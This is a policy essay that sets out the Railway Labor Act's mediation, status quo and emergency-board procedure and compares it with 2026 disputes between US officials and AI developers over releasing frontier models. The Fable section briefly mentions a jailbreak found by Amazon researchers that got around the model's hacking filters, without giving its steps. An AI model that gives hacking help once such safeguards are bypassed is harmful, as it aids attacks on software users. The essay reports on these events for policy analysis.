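# Mandatory mediation and cooling-off periods for contested AI deployment decisions

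## How the Railway Labor Act delays and mediates a dispute

Mandatory mediation and cooling-off periods are legal rules that require the parties to a dispute to negotiate with a neutral mediator's help, and to wait, before either may act alone. American railways have worked under such rules since 1926 and American airlines since 1936. It is an open question whether a similar procedure could govern disputes in which one side wants to release or deploy an AI system and another wants to stop it. Answering that question requires understanding how the railway and airline rules work.

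The original is the U.S. Congress's *Railway Labor Act* (1926), or RLA, which covers disputes between a carrier, meaning a railway or an airline, and its employees' unions. The union can strike, and the carrier can lock out its workers or impose new terms without their consent, but only after the RLA's procedure has run its course. Labour lawyers call these actions self-help. Until then, both sides are under a status quo obligation, a duty to leave pay, rules and working conditions as they were before the dispute arose. A federal agency, the National Mediation Board (NMB), mediates and decides when mediation is over. The president appoints its three members with the Senate's consent, and no more than two may belong to the same political party.

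The Railway Labor Act classifies disputes as major or minor by their subject, not by how much is at stake. Only major disputes, which are over making or changing a contract, go through the long procedure. Minor disputes, which are over what an existing contract means or how it applies to a grievance, go to an adjustment board, whose ruling binds both sides.

### What Congress had already tried

In the decades before the Railway Labor Act (RLA), work stoppages were often violent and federal soldiers faced striking railway workers, as the engineers' and trainmen's union, the BLET, recalled on the Act's centenary in 2026. Congress had been trying to deal with such stoppages since 1888. The National Mediation Board (1940) published an official history of those attempts, which makes most of the RLA's features easier to understand.

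The 1888 law offered arbitration if both sides wanted it, and let the president appoint a commission to investigate a dispute. In ten years nobody used the arbitration provisions. A commission investigated once, during the Pullman strike of 1894, and could do little to settle it. In 1898 the Erdman Act introduced government mediation. The railways refused to take part in the first attempt, and nobody used the law again for about eight years. But between December 1906 and 1913 the parties settled 61 cases under it, 26 by mediation alone. Congress responded in 1913 by creating a full-time mediation board under the Newlands Act. That board handled 148 cases by 1919 and settled 70 by mediation alone.

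Its weakness was that nobody could give a binding ruling on what a mediated agreement meant, and the unions complained that managers had taken to deciding this themselves. So when the train crews' unions demanded an eight-hour day in 1916 and the carriers offered arbitration, the unions refused and called a nationwide strike. Congress prevented the strike by writing the eight-hour day into law. President Wilson had also asked Congress to forbid strikes and lockouts until a government commission had investigated the dispute. Congress left that part out but enacted something similar ten years later.

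The Railroad Labor Board, which Congress set up in 1920, was the last attempt before the RLA and the worst received. It had nine members, three each for management, labour and the public, and no power to mediate. It held hearings and issued decisions that neither side had to obey. Congress expected public opinion to enforce these decisions, but the parties often flouted them. By the end of 1925, both carriers and unions wanted the board abolished.

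Railway managers and union representatives then wrote the replacement together. Their joint committee backed the bill, and Congress enacted it in May 1926. Both sides bitterly opposed compulsory arbitration, so the bill did not impose it for major disputes. That June, the *Locomotive Engineers Journal* explained the carriers' change of heart by saying that most railway executives had "decided to quit fighting the labor unions". This origin matters for anyone who would copy the Act, because the parties who had to live under the procedure had designed it themselves, after nearly forty years of trying others, and already recognised each other as bargaining partners.

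In 1934 Congress amended the Act to replace the original mediation board with the NMB and create the National Railroad Adjustment Board to rule on minor disputes. The amendments also let the NMB settle disputes over which union represents a group of workers, and penalised interference with the right to organise. In 1936 Congress extended the Act to airlines, except for the provisions on the railway adjustment board.

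### From the first notice to a strike

A contract under the RLA becomes open to change on an agreed date but stays in force until the parties replace it, as the National Mediation Board explains in its *Mediation Overview & FAQ*. A side that wants different terms must give the other at least 30 days' written notice of the changes it wants, known as a Section 6 notice after the relevant part of the Act. Within 10 days of the notice being received, the two sides must agree on a time and place for their first meeting, which must fall within the 30 days. The freeze on existing conditions begins with the notice.

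In October 1968, for example, National Airlines and its mechanics' union, the International Association of Machinists, exchanged 162 proposals for changing a contract of 25 articles. The proposals ranged from subcontracting and shift lengths to a new pension plan. The union later sued the NMB, and the appeals judge Harold Leventhal (1970) set out the details at length in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. National Mediation Board*.

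Direct talks come next, without a mediator or a time limit. At National, after five meetings in November, the parties agreed to start serious negotiations at 10:00 a.m. on 9 December, but the union declared a deadlock at 10:07 that morning.

If talks break off and ten days pass without either side requesting mediation or the NMB offering it, the freeze lifts and both sides may resort to self-help. Either side can prevent this by applying to the NMB, with or without the other's signature. The NMB can also step in without a request if it finds a labour emergency.

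Mediation has no time limit either. The NMB assigns a mediator, typically someone with a union or carrier background, who meets the sides separately or together and looks for terms that both could accept. The mediator cannot impose terms, but the NMB can decide where, when and for how long the parties meet, and it can call a recess. At National, the NMB docketed the dispute on 23 December 1968, did not assign a mediator until March, and replaced him the same month. By the end of June 1969 the parties had spent 179 hours in 48 joint sessions and had settled about 40 per cent of the proposals. *Labor contract negotiations in the airline industry* (von Nordenflycht and Kochan, 2003) found that airlines took an average of 1.3 years to get from the opening of talks to a contract, and that about half of the negotiations went to mediation.

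When the NMB concludes that more mediation will not produce an agreement, it urges both sides, as a last resort, to submit the remaining issues to binding arbitration. People in the industry call this offer the proffer. If both accept, each side names one or two arbitrators, those arbitrators choose the neutral member or members, and the panel decides. A federal court will enforce the award and can set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or a ruling on questions the parties never submitted. Either side may refuse the proffer without breaching any legal duty.

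If either side refuses arbitration, the NMB notifies both in writing that mediation has failed. This notice releases them from mediation and starts a 30-day cooling-off period, during which the status quo stays in place. The NMB normally calls the parties back during this period, often near the end, for what negotiators call "super mediation". If the 30 days pass without a deal, the union can strike and the carrier can impose its last offer, unless the president has appointed an emergency board.

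An emergency board is a temporary panel that investigates one dispute and recommends terms. Before one can be created, the NMB must judge that the dispute threatens "substantially to interrupt interstate commerce" to a degree that would deprive some section of the country of "essential transportation service". Congress did not define these terms. According to *The Railway Labor Act*, by the Congressional Research Service attorney Angie Welborn (2002), the NMB has in the past considered a stoppage's effect on the whole economy, the immediate losses of shippers, travellers and transport companies, and military logistics. The NMB then notifies the president, who decides whether to appoint a board. If the president declines, the Act places no further restraint on the parties.

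The president chooses how many members a board has, and none may have a financial or other interest in a carrier or a railway union. The board usually takes sworn testimony and written submissions, and it must report within 30 days. After the report, the parties have another 30 days to consider its nonbinding recommendations, while the NMB continues to mediate and the freeze remains in effect.

The procedure is then over, and self-help is lawful unless Congress intervenes. The Supreme Court accepted in 1917, when it upheld the eight-hour law, that Congress may settle a railway labour dispute by statute. Congress has since used that power to lengthen waiting periods, order arbitration and impose terms, as it did on the freight railways in 2022.

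The status quo obligation applies throughout this process, from the notice to the last day. It binds unions and carriers as organisations, but individual employees remain free to quit. The NMB does not enforce the obligation. A side that believes the other has violated it or is bargaining in bad faith has to go to court.

The fixed periods total 120 days: 30 for the notice, 30 after mediation, 30 for an emergency board and 30 after its report. An average airline negotiation lasts about sixteen months. Most of the delay comes from talks and from mediation, which SMART's *Summary of Collective Bargaining Process under the Railway Labor Act*, a one-page flow chart from a rail union, lists as having "unlimited duration". The National Airlines dispute was fifteen months old and had not yet reached its first cooling-off period when Leventhal's court ruled on it in January 1970. Copying only the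 30-day pauses would leave out the larger part of the mechanism.

### Two boards for commuter railways

In 1981 Congress added a separate procedure, Section 9A, for commuter railways that governments both fund and operate. It begins when ordinary mediation ends, and it differs from the ordinary procedure in who can demand an emergency board, how long the freeze lasts, and what the last board does.

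On an ordinary railway, only the president can decide to create a board, and only after the NMB's finding. On a commuter railway, if the president has not acted, either party or the governor of any affected state may ask for a board, and the president must then create one, even if nobody has shown that a region would lose essential transport. Creating this first board freezes conditions for 120 days. The board investigates and recommends terms as usual. If the parties have not settled within 60 days of its creation, the NMB holds a public hearing, where each side must testify about why it has not accepted the recommendations.

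After 120 days either party or a governor may ask for a second board, and again the president must create one. This board uses final-offer selection, in which each side has 30 days to submit its final offer and the board then has 30 days to report which offer is more reasonable. The board cannot choose a compromise, so a side that submits an inflated offer risks losing everything it asked for. A last freeze of 60 days follows the report. These periods total 120 + 30 + 30 + 60 = 240 days from the creation of the first board, on top of the 30-day cooling-off period that follows the end of mediation.

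Even the second board's choice is not binding, though Congress set penalties for defying it. If the board picks the carrier's offer and the employees strike anyway, they lose their railway unemployment benefits during the strike. If it picks the employees' offer and the carrier's refusal leads to a strike, the carrier loses any payments due to it under mutual-aid agreements with other carriers. Neither penalty rules out a stoppage. On the Long Island Rail Road, the second board chose the unions' offer in March 2026 and the railway rejected it, as *Trains* reported in *Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR*. A strike followed. It ended in a voluntary agreement in May, according to *Deal Reached on LIRR* (2026), a statement from TCU, one of the unions.

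| Stage | Other railways and airlines | Publicly run commuter railways |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of changes | At least 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Direct talks | No limit | No limit |
| NMB mediation | No limit; the NMB decides when it ends | No limit; the NMB decides when it ends |
| Offer of binding arbitration | Either side may refuse | Either side may refuse |
| Cooling-off period after mediation | 30 days | 30 days |
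| First emergency board | President's choice, after an NMB finding; 30 days to report | President must create one if a party or governor asks; 30 days to report |
| Freeze linked to the first board | Until 30 days after the report | 120 days from the board's creation, with a public hearing if there is no settlement within 60 |
| Second emergency board | None | 30 days for final offers, then 30 days to choose one |
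| Last freeze | None | 60 days after the second report |
| Longest fixed delay after mediation ends | About 90 days | About 270 days |

The National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Board Overview* gives the delay from a first board under the commuter procedure as "generally" 60 days. The statute sets it at 120 days, and the table uses that figure.

### Why delay should produce a settlement

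The procedure does not force the two sides to agree. Its designers bet that if neither side can yet strike or impose new terms, and neither knows when it will be able to, they will usually find a deal they prefer to more waiting. Justice Hugo Black gave the fullest account of this reasoning in a 1969 Supreme Court opinion on a dispute between the Detroit and Toledo Shore Line railway and its union. Among other reasons, he wrote that delay gives tempers time to cool, makes rational bargaining easier, and lets public support for a settlement build.

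The delay also affects bargaining power. A dispute usually starts because one side wants a change soon, but the Act lets the other side keep the existing terms in place throughout what Black called "an almost interminable process". A union that wants higher pay keeps working at the old rates, and a carrier that wants smaller crews keeps paying for the larger ones. The side that wants the change loses more with every month it holds out, so it often does better to make concessions and reach an agreement sooner.

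That reasoning explains why the impatient side would compromise but not why the comfortable side would, since a party that likes the existing terms gains from each month of delay. The risk for that party is that the delay will end and the other side will be free to strike or impose new terms. The Act therefore needs a delay long enough to wear down the party in a hurry and a threat of release credible enough to worry the other. The NMB controls both because it decides how long mediation lasts.

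Neither side controls how long mediation lasts or knows when it will end. If there were a fixed deadline, both sides could simply wait for it and prepare for a stoppage. Without one, a party that refuses to compromise may be prolonging mediation by a month or by a year. The parties can ask the NMB to release them from mediation, but it can refuse. The NMB attributes the rarity of strikes to this discretion and to its mediators' skill, and reports that 97 per cent of its mediation cases are resolved without an interruption of service.

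The National Airlines case tested the limits of the NMB's discretion. The union first demanded a proffer of arbitration in January 1969, five weeks after the NMB had docketed the dispute, and asked again in March. When the NMB kept mediating, the union sued. The trial judge asked why the NMB thought mediation could still succeed. The NMB declined to answer, arguing that a mediator who had to justify continuing could no longer mediate, and the judge ordered it to make the proffer.

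Leventhal and his colleagues reversed that order. He reasoned that the decision to continue mediation rests partly on the mediators' private judgment of each side's motives and good faith, and that a mediator who disclosed this judgment in court would lose the trust of whichever side it reflected badly on. A court may therefore look only at outward facts, such as how many meetings the parties have held and which issues they have discussed, and it must presume that the NMB had good reasons if any can be imagined. He added that time spent on the lawsuit does not count as time spent in mediation, so a party that sues to end mediation may only prolong it. He allowed a narrow exception for cases in which the NMB kept the parties in mediation on a patently arbitrary basis with no genuine hope of agreement.

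This is a great deal of unreviewed power for three officials. The parties can reject any terms that mediation produces, and Leventhal's opinion relies heavily on that freedom, but they must keep attending even when one of them reasonably believes the talks are futile. Carriers and unions accepted this arrangement in 1926 partly because the alternative they feared was a government body that fixed wages, and a mediator who could only make them wait was much less threatening than an arbitrator.

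The Act introduces publicity late and keeps it separate from mediation. Its drafters considered letting the mediation board report the facts of a dispute, but decided against it because they wanted both sides to keep accepting the board as impartial. One witness told Congress that the public would much rather see a controversy settled than read a statement about why it could not be. The drafters instead gave the public role to the emergency board, which the president creates anew for each dispute. Its members can risk offending one side because they will not have to mediate between the same parties the following year. Once they have published terms that disinterested people think fair, a side that refuses those terms has to explain itself to passengers, shippers and politicians. On commuter railways, it has to do so under questioning at a public hearing.

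It is hard to tell how much public pressure achieves by itself. The Railroad Labor Board of 1920 had little but public opinion to enforce its decisions, and the parties ignored many of them. An emergency board makes its recommendations under better conditions, because long private talks have usually narrowed the issues and Congress may impose the board's terms. A carrier or union that expects Congress to do so has a reason to accept the terms besides avoiding embarrassment.

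The process also depends on the freeze binding both sides, because one party has no reason to wait if the other can take what it wants in the meantime. In the Shore Line case, the railway went ahead with the disputed new work assignments at a distant point on the line while mediation was still under way, and the union responded by threatening to strike. Black thought the union's reaction entirely predictable.

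## How disputes over AI releases were handled in 2026

When the US government began objecting to the release of particular AI models in 2026, it had no procedure like the RLA's. No statute required a company to give notice of a release, limited how long officials could hold a model back, or named anyone to judge whether an objection was sound. Three disputes arose between April and July, all over frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current AI capabilities. In each, officials worried that the model could find software flaws and help attackers exploit them.

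### The request to limit Mythos

The first restriction was voluntary and came from the developer. On 7 April Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It set no date for releasing models this capable more widely, and said that doing so would depend on safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

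By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos. White House officials privately told the company they disagreed, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, and an unnamed official confirmed this to reporters on 29 April. One concern was security, and a few unauthorised users had already got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint".

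Press accounts of the objection mention no law that officials invoked, but Anthropic kept talking to them and did not announce the expansion until 2 June. It then added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had resisted. This followed several weeks of what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described as close collaboration with the government and others. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reported that the new partners were based in more than 15 countries.

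An informal objection stayed in effect for about five weeks and ended in agreement. Waiting was probably easy for both sides. Anthropic itself thought Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the government wanted to use it even while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

While those talks went on, officials were drafting an executive order that would make such consultation routine. Trump was to sign it on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called it off. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning to tell him that parts of the industry worried voluntary review could become licensing, which would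 bar companies from releasing a model until an authority approved it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, so several could have been waiting for review at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, runs on $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million to do the work that Trump's AI plan assigns to it, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged the drawbacks of a long window but thought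 them worth accepting. On 26 May, seventeen days before the next emergency, they warned that without a settled process such an emergency would get "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up in short order".

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). It shortened the 90-day period to 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

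President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", a designation that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If it does, the developer could give the government access for testing for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order provides for no mediator, and it leaves open what happens if the testers find something alarming and the developer wants to go ahead. A developer also cannot sue to hold the agencies to the 30 days, because the order creates no rights that a court could enforce.

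The signed order kept the disclaimer that its drafters had written to reassure the industry, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section. It does not affect powers they already hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

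### Fable and Mythos go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners working on cyber defence. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had explicit approval. Government sources said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that they had warned the company it would be the first test case for the new executive order. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have considered their approval provisional. The framework that might have settled the question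 was not due for almost two months.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

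Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow, and the models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

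Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic "until further notice" from giving any foreign national access to either model without an individual licence from his department, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick appears to have intended this. When Amodei called him that night to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

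He used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department does not publish these letters, and has often used them to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

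The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes these difficulties and reports that one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had already sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to ask the department what authority and facts it was relying on, and whether it had skipped a public notice process that the export-control statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

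### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration says it used compulsion only after its requests failed. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

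A month later, in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary in charge of export controls, publicly defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

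Anthropic published its account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), on the night of the shutdown. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted largely of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company had obtained a report that it believed was the basis of the directive, and found that other public models could do the same things. It complied, but argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. A source close to the company denied to Fox Business that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything.

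In its statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. The dispute was over how officials should use the power to block deployments, on what evidence, and how quickly.

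Anthropic later tested eight models, including some of its own weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and said that all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Reuters journalist Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Administration officials, by contrast, told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A competent panel with access to the models could probably have decided between these conflicting claims within days, but none existed.

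Officials also described the problem in different ways, and each description implied a different remedy. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Sacks objected to the jailbreak and hoped Fable would return once Anthropic had dealt with it. Another official, whose remark was repeated in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could repair a filter but could not harden the government's networks, and nobody had told it in writing which remedy would end the restriction.

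Transformer argued that the administration had created the worst kind of licensing: arbitrary, after the fact and without agreed thresholds. It added that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to the company. Sacks denied any connection with the dispute. In the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was arriving in private letters to single companies. The Republican Keith Self questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement by the agency before scrutinising its policies.

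Urgency is the government's best defence, and it was a good reason to act on the first night. Fable was already in public use, so a thirty-day notice period like the one for railways would have left it running for a month while officials believed attackers could exploit it. But urgency does not explain why the next eighteen days passed without a deadline, a written account of the evidence or anyone outside the dispute to examine it.

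### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and the two sides met almost daily. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to a US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts could both be true, since testers can consider a safeguard strong and still want it stronger, but the public heard about the testers' findings from the two parties to the dispute.

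Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to revise the licence terms if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His spokesman, Benno Kass, told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America the leader in AI "while safeguarding our security".

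The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline (some outlets count 18 or 20, depending on the start and end dates they use). Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did and promised. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and that also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it undertook to:

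- give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards before broad release
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse
- dedicate staff and computing power to joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the whole industry

It also began drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale scores how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides could not agree whether a technique they were both examining mattered. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a framework of this kind might have prevented the export controls.

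The government got a technical fix and a promise of early access, which its own executive order had made voluntary. Anthropic, the only side losing customers during the talks, got its models back with filters it considered stricter than the evidence required.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case began before Anthropic's had ended. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, but released it only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that about 20 organisations got access. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance, and officials had asked it to start with a limited preview. The request followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the administration would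 approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI was under no legal order, but it had seen that a competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks after the competitor declined a similar request. One person familiar with events had already told Axios that the directive amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. An administration official similarly said that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government first. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. These statements are hard to reconcile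 with the disclaimer in the executive order, whatever its legal effect.

The preview had no fixed length. OpenAI promised only that general availability would follow "in the coming weeks", and held daily technical discussions with officials in the meantime. It announced the wide release in July, about a week after Fable's return. OpenAI had accepted the process but said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, DW reported. Altman was more positive on television, calling the talks "very productive" and saying that both sides would learn from a first attempt.

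Nobody in government took responsibility for the outcome. Days after Lutnick publicly announced that his department had approved Fable, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. A company planning its next launch could not tell from these two statements whether it needed permission.

### Measured against the railway procedure

The framework due on 1 August was supposed to remove this kind of doubt. Agencies finished it that month but kept it secret. They have a plausible security reason to hide the test itself, since a list of the hacking abilities that most worry the NSA would interest attackers. That reason applies much less to deadlines, the steps a developer must take, or who decides. Even if participating companies know all of these things from the framework, customers and rival developers cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

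The release disputes lacked most of what makes the RLA's delays tolerable to the parties. None involved a neutral third party. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the export controls, the NSA wanted to use Mythos-class models as well as guard against them, and the company that raised the alarm had a large stake in Anthropic. CAISI's staff could not act as an emergency board while reporting to one of the parties, though they may well be excellent testers.

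Mediation under the Railway Labor Act has no fixed time limit either, but the National Mediation Board, which controls its length, has no stake in the contract. In June the Commerce Department was a party to the dispute and also controlled how long it lasted. A railway union is free to act once the last freeze expires, but Anthropic had no such date and could only keep offering changes until officials were satisfied.

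Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their plans before launching, and in the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 cases officials objected early enough for the companies to adjust. Only the Fable directive came after launch, and it took effect immediately. It was also the only restriction the government imposed by law, and it disrupted the most customers.

| Episode | Notice | Fixed clock | Neutral third party | Published reasons | Defined end |
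|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLA major dispute, for comparison | At least 30 days, in writing | 30-day periods after mediation; none during it | NMB, then an emergency board if the president appoints one | Emergency board's report | Yes: self-help becomes lawful unless Congress acts |
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, April to June | Informal; officials objected before the expansion | None; lasted about five weeks | None | None; unnamed officials spoke to the press | None; ended by agreement |
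| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 90 minutes by phone, on the company's account; the letter took effect at once | None; "until further notice" | None; CAISI and the NSA tested the fixes | Letter not published; officials explained themselves in the press and later to Congress | None; the Commerce Department decided |
| GPT-5.6 limited preview, June to July | Informal; officials made their request before the launch | None; "in the coming weeks" | None | Brief statements from OpenAI; no formal findings | None; wide release followed talks |
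| Executive Order 14409, June | Developer may offer early access | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None; agencies do the testing | None required; the benchmark is classified | Access window ends, but no rule covers a continuing disagreement |
| Review framework, August | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

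## The case for a required waiting period and a neutral board

In the disputes of 2026, neither the companies nor the officials could say how long a restriction would last or who would decide whether it was justified. A procedure modelled on the Railway Labor Act would settle both points in advance. A developer would announce a release some weeks ahead, and any agency that objected would have to give its reasons. If one did, the developer would hold the release while a mediator, and then a neutral board, worked on the dispute. The wait would end on a date both sides could calculate from the start.

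Nobody appears to have published a proposal that applies the RLA to AI releases by name, but the case for one can draw on complaints that safety groups, senators and developers have made about the current arrangements.

The safety groups object that companies decide for themselves what is safe to release. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate's leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A statutory waiting period would also bind a company that did not want to cooperate. Mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than mistaken release, because a developer can still release a model it held back,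 but nobody can undo an attack that a released model made possible.

Developers have a different problem because they cannot predict what officials will do. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By mid-September, technology executives were asking for regulation (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Under a fixed procedure, a developer would give up some weeks of sales. In return, officials would have to put their objection in writing, defend it before people who do not work for them, and lift the hold on a known date.

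That date is the main difference from licensing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described a "release gate" at which regulators could decide whether to authorise a risky model. If independent tests did not show it to be acceptably safe, they could demand more tests, safeguards or training. The developer cannot release the model until the regulator agrees. Under an RLA-style procedure, the board can only delay the release and publish its findings, and the developer can release when the time runs out, even if the agency still disagrees.

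The 2026 disputes offer a good argument for mediation. All three ended on terms between full release and none: a longer list of approved partners for Mythos, a stricter filter for Fable, and a limited preview before the wide release of GPT-5.6. An evaluator can report that a safeguard fails, but somebody still has to work out which combination of filters, customers and dates both sides can accept. A mediator could also hear in confidence what each side would not tell the other, such as which government systems were exposed or how a company's filters work. In June, officials gave several reasons for restricting Fable, each with a different remedy, and a mediator would have begun by finding out which remedy they would accept.

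### Warner's two bills

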